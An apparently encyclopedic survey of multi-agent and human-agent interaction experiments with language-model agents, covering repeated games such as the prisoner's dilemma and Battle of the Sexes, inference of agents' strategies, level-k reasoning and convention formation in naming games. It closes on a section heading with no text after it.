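# Multi-agent and human-agent interaction experiments as tests of AI agent behaviour

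## What an interaction experiment is

In an interaction experiment, the behaviour of at least one artificial intelligence (AI) agent depends on what another agent or a person does, and the researcher varies a condition to see its effect. Researchers use these experiments to test claims about how AI agents cooperate, compete, bargain, conform or deceive. Designs range from two agents choosing between two options to simulated worlds that run for weeks and field trials with members of the public.

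An agent here is a language model (or another learned system) together with the prompt, memory and tools through which it acts. The scaffold is the software that supplies the memory and tools and calls the model again after each step. In the graduate textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) call the scaffold a "harness" and define an agent as the model plus its harness. A finding about an agent therefore depends on both the model and the scaffold, and may not hold for the same model with a different scaffold.

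A run, or episode, is one complete execution of the experiment from a fresh start, with no memory carried over from earlier runs. The treatment is the condition the researcher changes between otherwise identical runs.

### Two basic games

Many experiments take their tasks from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A payoff is the points or money a player receives for a given combination of choices. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets a higher payoff by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The payoffs below come from *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017). The first number in each cell is player A's payoff.

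| Prisoner's dilemma | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If A thinks B will cooperate with probability *p*, cooperating earns A an average of 3*p* points and defecting earns 4*p* + (1 − *p*) = 3*p* + 1. Defecting therefore earns one point more on average, whatever the value of *p*. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice.

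In a coordination game, players gain by making matching choices. A common example is the stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but either can catch a hare alone.

| Stag hunt | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Here cooperating earns A an average of 4*p* and defecting earns 2*p* + 1, so cooperating is better whenever *p* is above one half. The game has two Nash equilibria in which each player makes a definite choice, one where both cooperate and one where both defect. Which one a pair reaches depends on what each player expects of the other. According to Leibo and colleagues, a player in the stag hunt may defect out of fear that the partner will not cooperate, while the prisoner's dilemma adds greed as a motive, since a player can also gain by exploiting a cooperator.

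The choice of game affects what a researcher can conclude from a failure to cooperate. An agent that defects in the prisoner's dilemma may have worked out that defecting benefits it or may have misunderstood the game, and its choice doesn't show which. Van Duijn and colleagues point out that games of pure cooperation remove this ambiguity. The players have no competing interests and so no reason to defect, which means a failure shows a lack of skill at coordinating.

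### Why agents need testing together

Researchers cannot work out how agents will perform together by testing each one alone and adding up the results, although that would be cheaper. Suppose an agent cooperates in the first round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma and then copies its partner's last move, except that it defects once by mistake, in round 5 of 20. If its partner is a program that always cooperates, the agent defects in that round and cooperates in the other 19. If its partner is a second agent that follows the same rule, the second agent copies the mistake in round 6, while the first goes back to cooperating because its partner cooperated in round 5. In round 7 they swap. Exactly one of them defects in every round from round 5 to the end, and each finishes with 44 points, against 60 for a pair that never makes a mistake. The test with the cooperative program gave no sign of this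 loss, even though the agent followed the same rule in both tests.

Asking an agent what it would do cannot replace an interaction experiment either, because the agent may act differently in practice. In the game Bach or Stravinsky, two players want to attend the same concert but prefer different composers, and over many rounds a sensible pair takes turns. van Duijn and colleagues recount an experiment in which GPT-4, a model from 2023, could state the turn-taking solution when asked but did not take turns when it played. Newer models may well do better, but a questionnaire would not show whether they do.

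Outside the laboratory, too, a group of agents can behave in ways that its members' individual behaviour does not reveal. *Machine behaviour* (Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues, 2019), a review, cites flash crashes, which are sudden collapses in market prices that trading algorithms cause unintentionally by reacting to one another. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) considers a single company whose personnel, IT and finance agents hand work to each other. It argues that making each agent safe does not guarantee a safe collection, even when one organisation controls them all, because one agent's error becomes the next agent's input and agents built on similar models tend to fail on the same cases. *A new sociology of humans and machines* (Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues, 2024) claims that in networks of people and machines,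 nobody can deduce the collective outcome from the behaviour of either alone.

When researchers test agents together, small variations in one agent's output affect everything that follows, so results differ more from run to run. It is also harder to tell why a team of agents outperforms a single one. The cause may be the collaboration, the rules for taking turns, the wording of the role descriptions or the extra computation that several agents use. Van Duijn and colleagues list all four as possible explanations for published results. A researcher can rule out the last by giving a single agent as much computation as the team uses.

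### How the method developed

Computer programs played each other in experiments long before language models existed. Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited game theorists to submit programs for a tournament of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Anatol Rapoport's entry, tit for tat, won both this tournament and a larger second one. It follows the copying rule in the example above. Every entry was a rule that Axelrod could read, so he could explain each result by going through the moves.

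Economists added computer players to experiments with people, mostly as a control. In 2002 Daniel Houser and Robert Kurzban studied a game in which members of a group decide how much to pay into a shared fund. Some participants played with other people. Others played with computers, so generosity could not explain any money they paid in. They still paid in, and Houser and Kurzban concluded that about half of the cooperation usually seen in this game comes from confusion about the rules.

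Researchers stopped writing agents' strategies by hand when they used reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. Leibo and colleagues placed two learning agents in a grid world where each apple was worth one point. An agent could also fire a beam, which earned no points directly but removed the other agent for a fixed time after two hits. The researchers varied how fast apples grew back and how long a hit agent stayed out, trained the agents for 40 million steps in each setting, and counted how often they fired. Agents fired often if they had trained where apples were scarce, and less if apples had been plentiful.

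Two years later Rahwan and colleagues proposed "machine behaviour" as a separate field, modelled on the study of animal behaviour. They distinguished three scales of inquiry: single machines, collectives of machines, and mixed groups of machines and people. They observed that most existing work came from the engineers who had built the systems and who measured performance on set tasks. They wanted the new field to centre on randomised experiments and other methods from the behavioural sciences.

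Language models then made it possible to build agents that converse. In 2023 Joon Sung Park and colleagues published *Generative Agents*, in which 25 agents with written biographies and a store of memories lived in a simulated town, exchanged news and organised a party. Their strategies came from a model trained on an enormous body of human writing, rather than from a programmer's rule or rewards within the game. That writing quite possibly included accounts of the prisoner's dilemma and of Axelrod's tournaments.

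### What the results are evidence about

Researchers use interaction experiments to study different things, and an experiment can be good evidence about one of them and poor evidence about another. Some want to know how the AI agents behave, usually because people are about to rely on them. Others use agents as stand-ins for people. *Beyond Static Responses* (2025) argues for this use because researchers can repeat and manipulate social dynamics in groups of agents in ways that human groups do not allow, but it warns that agents may agree too early or behave too much alike. Still others study theories of interaction, where the agents only need to satisfy the theory's assumptions and need not resemble people.

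The apple experiment belongs with the theories. Leibo and colleagues also built a hunting game, Wolfpack, and worked out the payoffs that cooperative and aggressive strategies earned against each other in both games. Both games were prisoner's dilemmas, but the same factor encouraged cooperation in one and discouraged it in the other. Reducing either game to a two-by-two table would hide this effect, and that conclusion holds whether or not people or language models behave like the agents in the grid.

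A result can support a claim about AI agents without supporting the same claim about people. *Interaction Theater* (2026), a study of an online network populated by AI agents, summarises a 2024 experiment on opinions in which language-model agents converged on the scientifically accurate view. This is direct evidence about those agents, and useful to anyone who plans to let them deliberate. It does not show that people would converge too, and human groups often split into camps. The agents split in this way only after the researchers changed the prompts to make them do so, which is weak evidence of what causes splits among people. Researchers need a separate comparison with human data to apply a result to people, but not to make a claim about the agents themselves.

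### From a vague claim to a test

The claim that agents cooperate less when told that their partner is an AI is so vague that almost any result would fit it. Testing it requires defining "agents", "cooperate" and "less", and specifying what the agents are told in the comparison condition.

A testable version might be that, in the first round of the prisoner's dilemma above, agents built on one named model have a cooperation rate at least ten percentage points lower when the prompt describes the partner as "an AI agent" than when it describes the partner as "a person". The first description is the treatment and the second is the control. A third group of runs, in which the prompt mentions only "another player", helps show whether a gap between the first two groups arises because the word "AI" lowers cooperation or because the word "person" raises it.

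The measure is the share of runs in which the agent cooperates in round one, before the partner's behaviour can influence it. Later rounds can serve as a secondary measure if the partner is the same short program in every run, so that only the description differs. *LLM Agents as Programmable Subjects* (2025), a preprint proposing a general framework for such studies, adds two requirements. First, rewording a description without changing its meaning should not change the result, which the researcher can check by writing each description in several ways. Second, the model must stay the same within a run, although companies sometimes update their models without notice. Mixing runs from different groups in random order, instead of running one group after another, keeps an update between runs from being mistaken for an effect of the treatment.

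The researcher should write down beforehand what would count against the claim. Suppose that 60 per cent of agents cooperate with "a person" and 58 per cent with "an AI agent", over 1,000 runs each. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference then stretches from a rise of about two points to a drop of about six. A ten-point drop lies well outside it, and the claim fails as stated. With 100 runs each, the same two-point gap would have an interval of nearly 14 points on either side and would settle nothing. (The arithmetic treats every run as an independent observation, which is questionable when all of them come from one model.)

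Internal validity is the degree to which the treatment, and nothing else, explains the result. The fixed partner, random order and reworded prompts all strengthen it, though the phrase "an AI agent" could still make the model more likely to recognise the exercise as a test. The design is weak on external validity, the degree to which the result holds outside the experiment. An agent that negotiates a purchase over several days is not given a payoff table, and it may have to infer what kind of partner it has. The experiment also varies only the prompt's description of the partner. To learn whether agents behave differently with real AI partners, a researcher would also have to vary the actual partner and combine each kind of partner with each description.

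### The objection that nothing is interacting

Some computer scientists doubt that language-model agents interact in any serious sense. The position paper *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark* (La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues, 2025) argues that work on these agents borrows the vocabulary of multi-agent systems, a field decades older than language models, without its substance. In that field, an agent has to be reactive, proactive and social. Developers train language models to answer a user, not to deal with other agents, and the models' apparent cooperation often follows a script the programmer wrote. La Malfa and colleagues argue that many "multi-agent" systems only pool answers, for example by majority vote. Others pass text along a fixed sequence, whereas real agents act at the same time and interrupt each other. The paper also objects that natural language is too ambiguous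 for communication between machines, since "a car is coming" can be information, a warning or a request.

In an interaction experiment, the agents' behaviour depends on one another's. If five copies of a model answer separately and a program counts the votes, there is no such dependence, so the study is not an interaction experiment. A fixed sequence is a partial case, since the second agent responds to the first but the first never responds to the second. Researchers can check for dependence by replacing the partner's messages with messages from an unrelated run. If the agent's choices stay the same, the agents were not interacting.

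The complaint that the models lack social ability is less damaging to the experiments, because an agent that reasons badly about its partner still acts, and an experiment can measure how well it does. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a benchmark that measured this with two cooperative games. In Overcooked, a kitchen game in which both players can see everything, language-model agents could match or beat systems trained specially for the game. In Hanabi, a card game in which every move requires reasoning about what the partner believes, the best of them, built on the now outdated GPT-4-turbo, reached only about half the maximum score, even with extra reasoning steps in its scaffold. *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm* (2026) answers La Malfa and colleagues along similar lines, since it is about how influence and information spread among agents as they are,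 not how engineers ought to design them.

La Malfa and colleagues' strongest criticism concerns emergence, the appearance of group behaviour that nobody programmed. They write that researchers in influential studies let a simulation run and then report whatever looked interesting, without a definition that could prove the report wrong or a way to distinguish coordination from coincidence or from what a capable model would have done alone. A single run of a simulated town is open to this criticism, however lifelike it looks. Answering it requires a measure chosen in advance, repeated runs, and a comparison group in which the agents cannot communicate.

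## Repeated games between two agents

In the smallest interaction experiment, two agents play the same game several times, each choosing between two options every round. The researcher knows every payoff and can calculate how much an agent lost by making each choice. A round takes one short call to each model, so researchers can run hundreds of games and change one detail at a time.

### From a payoff table to a prompt

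Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, used a simple version of the procedure:

1. They wrote out the payoff table as rules in plain sentences. They called the two options F and J, so that a model could not react to words such as "cooperate".
2. In each round they joined the rules, a record of earlier rounds and a question asking for the next choice, and sent this prompt to each model separately. Neither model saw the other's choice for that round, which made the choices simultaneous.
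3. They asked for an answer of one token (a word or part of a word) and took whichever of F and J the model rated more probable. They set the temperature, which controls how much chance enters into a model's output, to zero.
4. A program looked up the payoffs, added both players' choices and points to the record, and began the next round. Each game lasted ten rounds.

The models have no memory between calls, so an agent can react to its partner only through the record in the prompt.

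Akata and colleagues scored each agent by dividing its points by the most it could have earned if both players had made the choices best for it. This score measures how well an agent does for itself rather than how cooperative it is. In their prisoner's dilemma, two players who cooperate get 8 points each, two who defect get 5 each, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 10 while the cooperator gets none. Two agents that always cooperate therefore score 0.8 each, while an agent that defects against a cooperator in every round scores 1.

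Akata and colleagues ran 144 games from six families, one of which is the prisoner's dilemma family. In win-win games, one outcome is best for both players. In unfair games, one player can always come out ahead, and in cyclic games, no pair of choices is stable. In biased games, players gain by matching but prefer different matches. In second-best games, both players do better if they settle on their second-best option. GPT-4 scored 0.99 in win-win games, 0.87 in the prisoner's dilemma family, 0.80 in biased games and 0.76 in second-best games. It scored 0.85 overall, while the other four models ranged from 0.70 (Llama 2) to 0.84 (text-davinci-003). These averages are hard to interpret because even ideal partners cannot reach 1 in every game. The researchers therefore looked more closely at two games, in which they added partners that followed a fixed program.

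### Retaliation after one defection

One of these programs defected in the first round of the prisoner's dilemma and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 cooperated in round 1 and defected in every round after that. *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023), the preprint of the study, also reports that GPT-4 went back to cooperating in round 3 when it was told that the other player sometimes makes mistakes. The table lists the calculated points for both cases and two others, with GPT-4's points first. The second row assumes that GPT-4 kept cooperating throughout.

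| GPT-4's play | Round 1 | Round 2 | Each of rounds 3–10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 0, 10 | 10, 0 | 10, 0 | 90, 10 |
| Told that the partner can make mistakes | 0, 10 | 10, 0 | 8, 8 | 74, 74 |
| Told the partner's whole plan | 5, 5 | 10, 0 | 10, 0 | 95, 5 |
| Hypothetical: forgives at once | 0, 10 | 8, 8 | 8, 8 | 72, 82 |

Akata and colleagues call GPT-4 unforgiving. Because of how it played, the pair earned 100 points together when they could have earned 154. But GPT-4 earned 18 points more than it would have by forgiving, because this partner never punishes defection. From round 2 onwards, an agent that holds a grudge would make the same moves as one that exploits a harmless partner.

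Pairing an agent with suspicious tit for tat, which defects in round 1 and then copies its partner's previous move, would help show whether an agent that defects permanently is trying to maximise its points. An agent that cooperates throughout earns 72 points against this partner, while one that defects from round 2 onward earns 50. Permanent defection would therefore be a mistake for an agent trying to maximise its points.

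### Failure to take turns

The second game was the Battle of the Sexes, more recently called Bach or Stravinsky. If both players choose football, the first gets 10 points and the second 7. If both choose ballet, the first gets 7 and the second 10. If they choose differently, neither gets any points. The researchers wrote a program that alternated between the two options, as people often do, starting with the one GPT-4 preferred.

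GPT-4 chose football every time. It earned 10 points in each odd-numbered round and nothing in each even-numbered round, and finished with 50 points to the partner's 35. If it had alternated in step with the partner, both would have earned 85. Selfishness cannot explain this result, because always choosing football lowered GPT-4's own score.

GPT-4 noticed the pattern but did not use it to choose its own moves. When the researchers asked it to predict its partner's next move, it was right from round 5 onwards. When it observed two other players in the same game, it was right from round 3. The researchers then changed the prompt so that GPT-4 predicted the partner's move before choosing its own, a method they call social chain-of-thought. With this prompt, it began to alternate in round 5 (round 6 in the preprint). If it stayed in step after that, it would finish with 71 points.

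To test whether the improvement carried over to human partners, Akata and colleagues recruited 195 people online and told them they would play either a person or an artificial agent. All played GPT-4, some with the basic prompt and some with the social one. In the Battle of the Sexes, people who played the socially prompted version matched choices with it more often and earned more points. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation rose slightly but people's scores did not change detectably. Participants were also more likely to think the socially prompted version was human. No participants played each other, so the experiment doesn't show whether the prompt made GPT-4 as good a partner as a person.

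### Identifying the rule behind the moves

Ten rounds may be too few for an agent's behaviour to stabilise. In *Nicer Than Humans*, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024) had Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 play the prisoner's dilemma for 100 rounds against a program that cooperated at random with a fixed probability. They repeated each game 100 times. They first checked the models' comprehension by asking about the rules, earlier moves and current totals. The models answered most types of question correctly 80 to 100 per cent of the time. Llama 2 had done much worse with an earlier prompt that required it to add up the totals itself.

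The amount of history in the prompt also affected Llama 2's behaviour. Against a partner that always defected, it learned to defect within five to ten rounds. With the whole history in its prompt, it gradually returned to cooperating and was cooperating fully after round 50, but it kept defecting when the researchers showed it only the last ten rounds. Without the ten-round result, the model's trouble with long prompts could easily have been mistaken for forgiveness.

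In the main experiment, Llama 3 cooperated almost all the time with a partner that always cooperated, but in under 30 per cent of rounds with any other partner. A strategy called grim trigger, which cooperates until the partner first defects and then always defects, would produce this jump. A partner that cooperates with probability 0.9 first defects in round 10 on average, so grim trigger would cooperate in only about 10 of 100 rounds. A statistical comparison with known strategies also pointed to grim trigger. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 resembled grim trigger only with hostile partners, and came closer to unconditional cooperation once the partner cooperated more than about 60 per cent of the time.

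Fontana and colleagues describe Llama 3 as the most strategic of the three models, which is too favourable. A random partner's moves don't depend on what the agent does, so the agent scores more by defecting in every round, even if the partner always cooperates. The comparison with humans in the paper's title is also imprecise, because the human data come from earlier experiments under other conditions.

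Different rules can produce the same moves for a long time. Under the win-stay lose-shift rule, an agent repeats its last choice if its partner has just cooperated and switches if its partner has just defected. The table shows how agents following this rule and three others respond to a partner that defects in rounds 1 and 4 (C is cooperate, D is defect).

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
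| Partner | D | C | C | D | C | C |
| Always cooperate | C | C | C | C | C | C |
| Tit for tat | C | D | C | C | D | C |
| Grim trigger | C | D | D | D | D | D |
| Win-stay lose-shift | C | D | D | D | C | C |

Grim trigger and win-stay lose-shift produce different moves only in round 5, after the opponent's second defection. GPT-4 played against a program that defected only once, so its "unforgiving" record fits both rules equally well.

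Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, trained several classifiers to identify a player's strategy from its moves. The training games were played by programs that followed one of four strategies (always cooperate, always defect, tit for tat and win-stay lose-shift), with random errors added to 5 per cent of moves. The best classifier, a neural network that processes moves in order, was right about 94 per cent of the time. Applied to language-model agents, it labelled 34 per cent of GPT-4o's games win-stay lose-shift, 26 per cent always cooperate and 10 per cent always defect. It labelled 47 per cent of Llama 3.1 405B's games win-stay lose-shift, while Mistral Large's games were spread fairly evenly over all four strategies.

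The 94 per cent figure applies only to programs that follow one of the four rules. Grim trigger is not on the list, so an agent that used it would either get another label or be excluded, since the researchers kept only labels the classifier gave with over 90 per cent confidence. If neither player ever defects, three of the four rules give identical moves. Huynh and colleagues assigned every label that fitted in such cases, so the percentages depend partly on whom the agent played. A partner that defects at chosen moments, like the one in the table, gives better evidence of which rule the agent follows.

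### Newer models and the end of the game

The models in these experiments are old; the newest date from 2024. One clear difference in later models is how they play games with a known last round. Theory predicts that players will defect in the last round of a prisoner's dilemma, because there are no later rounds for their choice to affect. In a ten-round game, if both players will defect in round 10 anyway, they gain nothing by cooperating in round 9, and the same reasoning, called backward induction, applies back to round 1. Akata and colleagues found that GPT-4 played the last round like any other and did not respond to changes in the probability of another round.

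Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, tested GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini in a game modelled on international conflict. In each period, both agents choose to attack or do nothing. The payoffs rank as in the prisoner's dilemma, but any attack ends the game. In the baseline, the agents did not know how long the game could last. Three variants each made one change to the baseline, by adding a third agent, telling the agents there were exactly ten periods, or letting them send public messages. Chupilkin ran 80 games of each version, 20 per model. The last column below comes from the paper's counts of how many agents attacked.

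| Condition | Games that ended in an attack | Agents that attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 65% | 49% |
| Three agents | 81% | 62% |
| Known length | 100% | 83% |
| Messages | 43% | 26% |

In the game with three agents, the rise from 65 to 81 per cent is ambiguous, because an extra player makes at least one attack more likely even if no agent changes its behaviour. The share of agents that attacked (last column) also rose, which shows that the agents did become more aggressive.

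Telling the agents the length of the game had the largest effect. All 80 games of known length ended in an attack, 60 of them in the first period, and in their written reasoning the agents often worked backwards from period 10. The models' training text almost certainly contains this textbook argument, so the result does not show that they could work it out in an unfamiliar setting. The models also differed widely, which the averages do not show. Sonnet never attacked in the baseline but attacked in every game of known length, while 96 per cent of GPT-5's games across all conditions ended in an attack.

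This experiment provides little evidence about retaliation or forgiveness because the first attack ends the game. Of the 52 baseline attacks, 51 came in the first period, so most games amounted to a single choice.

### How far ahead an agent reasons

Level-k theory classifies players by how many steps of reasoning about others they take. A level-0 player does not think strategically, a level-1 player gives the best reply to level 0, a level-2 player gives the best reply to level 1, and so on. The usual test is a guessing game in which each player picks a number from 0 to 100 and the one closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If level-0 players average 50, level 1 guesses 33.3, level 2 guesses 22.2 and level 3 guesses 14.8. Endless reasoning leads to zero, the Nash equilibrium. People's guesses average about 37.

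*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026), a working draft, applies the theory to six sizes of the open model Qwen 2.5. Teo argues that an agent retrieves a level it associates with the type of game and keeps to it, without updating its beliefs during play. His evidence that bigger models reason more deeply in the guessing game is weak. Guesses fell with size only after he set aside two of the six models, and his p-value of 0.042 is the probability that four items in random order fall into the predicted order (1 in 24). The largest model guessed 44.44 at every temperature, which is two-thirds of two-thirds of 100 and is not one of the level-k guesses that start from 50.

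He has better evidence that agents do not adjust during a game. He used a public goods game, the shared-fund game that Houser and Kurzban studied, with four players who each receive 20 tokens a round. Each token contributed returns 0.4 tokens to every player, so contributing benefits the group but leaves the contributor worse off. People's contributions fell by 0.91 tokens a round, while the models' average contributions stayed flat or rose at every model size. The largest model contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game had no fixed end, but announcing the final round barely changed its contributions.

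Teo studied groups of four rather than pairs, but GPT-4's play in the Battle of the Sexes looks similar. It predicted that its partner would alternate but kept choosing football. The limitation may not apply to stronger models. Teo cites a 2026 benchmark by Affonso of 25 models in 38 games, in which capable models did switch to defecting in the last round.

More capable models may cooperate less if they calculate better. Shirado and Li (2025) compared reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, with ordinary ones in six economic games. The reasoning models cooperated less and were less willing to punish players who broke norms, and groups with more of them earned less over repeated play. Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026) found no clear difference in a larger study, *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, which tested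 41 open models in six group games. They scored the models' play from 0, the best outcome for the group, to 1, the Nash equilibrium. "Thinking" versions were only 0.02 closer to the selfish end, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.07 to 0.11. That interval is wide enough to include a moderate effect, so the two studies don't necessarily conflict.

Testing the same model with reasoning on and off would rule out other differences between models. The test should include games in which careful calculation favours cooperation, such as a repeated Battle of the Sexes. If reasoning reduces cooperation only where defection earns more points, the agent has become better at pursuing points but need not have become less sociable.

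### Separating disposition from wording

The order of the options in a prompt can make a model look cooperative. Akata and colleagues left out several small open models that chose whichever option came first more than 95 per cent of the time. Such a model cooperates in about 95 per cent of rounds when the cooperative option comes first and about 5 per cent when it comes second. Averaging the two orders gives 50 per cent, which could be mistaken for a moderate willingness to cooperate. Researchers should therefore balance the two orders and also report the results for each separately.

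GPT-4's behaviour was more stable. Akata and colleagues changed the order and names of the options, and expressed payoffs as points, dollars or coins. In the Battle of the Sexes, GPT-4 matched the alternating partner only half the time under every variation. In the prisoner's dilemma, joint cooperation stayed at or below 10 per cent except in two versions that used coins. Adding cover stories about a cooking competition and a joint project also made no important difference.

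Language had a larger effect in Huynh and colleagues' experiments. In a three-player public goods game, cooperation fell faster with Vietnamese prompts than with English ones. GPT-4o, when instructed to be cooperative, contributed far more in English, while Mistral Large behaved almost identically in both languages. Each average comes from only six to ten runs, so the smaller differences may be noise.

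A model that appears to change strategy may instead have misunderstood the game. Huynh and colleagues also multiplied every penalty in a prisoner's dilemma (printed as a payoff in the paper) by 0.1 or by 10, which leaves the best choice unchanged. GPT-4o defected more when the penalties were small, and Mistral Large defected more when they were large. The researchers suspect that Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes tried to maximise its penalties when it played in Vietnamese with the smallest numbers. Quizzing the model on the rules, as Fontana and colleagues did, can catch such errors.

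To separate a disposition from a reaction to phrasing, a researcher should both reword the prompt and, separately, change the payoffs while keeping the words. A disposition should survive the rewording and respond sensibly to the new payoffs. Akata and colleagues ran both tests in the Battle of the Sexes. When they shifted the payoffs step by step until the other option was better for GPT-4, it switched to that option and stuck to it just as firmly. Its persistence therefore depended on its own payoff, not on the letter used to label an option.

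Comparisons between models should use the same set of wordings for each. Suppose model A cooperates 80 per cent of the time under one wording and 40 per cent under another, while model B cooperates 70 and 30 per cent of the time. The change in wording lowers both rates by 40 points, but A is ten points more cooperative under each wording. If B's figures were 30 and 70 per cent instead, the averages would still differ by ten points, but which model was more cooperative would depend on the wording.

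### Whether game behaviour predicts anything else

An agent's behaviour in a game would be more useful to know about if it predicted how the agent behaves elsewhere. Kumar and colleagues tested whether it does by building teams of agents from the same 41 models and giving them scientific datasets to analyse. Four teams worked in sequence, passed results to one another and shared one budget. Another model graded their reports for accuracy, quality and completeness, each on a scale from 0 to 1.

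The number of credits a model drew in a shared-pool game was the most consistent predictor of how good its reports were. In the game, two groups of five players share a pool of 200 credits. Each player can draw up to 10, and drawing more improves its work. A group's output depends on the product of its five members' work quality and on the share of the pool left over. No player receives a payoff unless both groups reach a threshold of 50. Models that drew more credits wrote worse reports on all three measures. An increase of one standard deviation in credits drawn was associated with drops of 0.02 in accuracy, 0.16 in quality and 0.23 in completeness.

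Kumar and colleagues interpret heavy drawing as greed, but the payoffs make this uncertain. If all ten players draw five credits, each group's output is about 23 and everyone fails. If all draw six, it is about 54 and everyone succeeds. Drawing more than six wastes shared credits, but drawing fewer can make the project fail, so drawing less is not always more cooperative.

The other games gave mixed results. Models that made more effort in a coordination game wrote reports that were slightly more accurate but less complete and of lower quality. Models that contributed more to their group in a public goods game wrote less accurate and less complete reports. The findings do not support the idea that there is a single trait of cooperativeness that helps teams in general.

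They are also less certain than the paper's narrow intervals suggest. A model's game scores are the same in all its team runs, so the analysis effectively has only 41 cases from which to estimate the effects of six game measures and five controls for size and ability. But it treats 3,473 combinations of model and condition as separate observations, with no allowance for other characteristics that runs of one model share.

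In a part of the study that comes closer to a causal test, Kumar and colleagues prompted agents to think about what others believed and intended, much as Akata and colleagues had done with GPT-4. This moved play in the games towards the best outcome for the group but did little for the agents' scientific work. The teams' reports became slightly more complete, with no clear effect on accuracy or quality.

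Games could still be useful for screening because running all six took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 10.4 minutes for a single team run. Before relying on them, researchers would need to test whether game scores predict the performance of teams built from models outside the original 41 better than ordinary ability tests do.

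## Populations of agents that form conventions

A convention is a behaviour that a group shares even though another would have worked equally well, such as driving on the left. Two agents playing a coordination game can settle on the same choice. It is less obvious whether a whole population can do so when its members meet only in pairs and none of them sees the group.

### The naming game

Researchers usually study this with the naming game, in which agents try to use the same name for something. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran it with language models as follows:

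1. A program picks two agents at random from the population.
2. Each agent chooses a name from a fixed list without seeing the other's choice.
3. If the names match, both agents gain 100 points. If they differ, both lose 50.
4. The program adds both names and the payoff to each agent's memory, which holds its last five interactions, and picks a new pair.

The names were mostly single letters, which the program listed in a new random order each time so that no letter benefited from its position. The prompt described a game between "Player 1" and "Player 2" and did not mention a population, although agents usually changed partners between interactions. Agents earned points only for matching their current partner.

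An older, theoretical version of the game uses fixed rules instead of language models and is easier to follow by hand. Each agent keeps a list of names. A speaker says a name from its list, or invents one if the list is empty. If the name is not on the hearer's list, the hearer adds it. If the name is already there, both agents delete every other name from their lists. The table shows one possible sequence with four agents.

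| Step | Interaction | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A invents Q and says it to B | Q | Q | – | – |
| 2 | C invents M and says it to D | Q | Q | M | M |
| 3 | A says Q to C | Q | Q | M, Q | M |
| 4 | B says Q to C (match) | Q | Q | Q | M |
| 5 | C says Q to D | Q | Q | Q | M, Q |
| 6 | A says Q to D (match) | Q | Q | Q | Q |

After step 2, every agent agrees with one other agent. If A and B then met only each other, and C and D met only each other, the population would stay divided forever. Q spreads because C meets both A and B. But a match can also block agreement across the population. If C had spoken to D at step 4 and happened to choose M, they would have matched, C would have deleted Q, and the population would have returned to its state after step 2.

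### Convergence, collective bias and critical mass

Flint Ashery and colleagues began with populations of 24 agents and a list of ten letters. Every agent in a population ran on the same model: Llama 2, Llama 3 or Llama 3.1 (all with 70 billion parameters) or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With all four models, the agents came to use one letter, which took about 15 population rounds for three of the models and longer for Llama 2. (In the group's later work, a population round is as many pairings as there are agents.) Llama 3 populations also converged with 200 agents, and with all 26 letters on the list. In the 26-letter test they settled on A, which most agents chose before interacting with any other agent, so interaction explains little of that result.

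To separate the effect of interaction from such preferences, the researchers used a list of only two letters, Q and M. They measured which letter agents chose with an empty memory, then let 40 populations of each model play. In another experiment, they filled every agent's memory with one letter and introduced committed agents, which were scripted to always play the other letter. The critical mass is the smallest number of committed agents that gets the whole population to switch to their letter.

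| Model | First choices for M | Runs that settled on M | Critical mass against M | Critical mass against Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48.7% | 40 of 40 | 6 of 48 agents | 1 of 48 |
| Llama 3.1 | 50.8% | 40 of 40 | 10 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 | 5 of 24 | 5 of 24 |
| Llama 2 | 50.1% | 36 of 40 | 16 of 24 | 11 of 24 |

The agents' first choices were close to even, yet M became the convention in every run with Llama 3 and Llama 3.1. Flint Ashery and colleagues call this collective bias. Their evidence for it in Claude 3.5 Sonnet is weak. The runs split 26 to 14, and a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about 8 per cent of the time. Llama 3 populations choosing between F and J split 24 to 16, which is also compatible with chance.

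The critical mass ranged from 2 to 67 per cent of the population. Llama 3.1 populations abandoned Q even without committed agents. In similar experiments with people, the threshold was about 25 per cent. The figures for the models come from ten runs each, except for Llama 3, which had three. The Llama 3 agents also had a shorter memory and were in a larger population. Some of the difference between models may come from those settings.

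Agents that adapt to others can still influence a group's convention. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, a 2026 experiment, people and agents described the same shape to one another over 40 rounds, in groups where agents made up from none to three-quarters of the members. Agents moved towards the people's wording when there were few agents, and people moved towards the agents' wording when agents were the large majority. The groups agreed about equally well in both cases.

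### How a bias appears in unbiased agents

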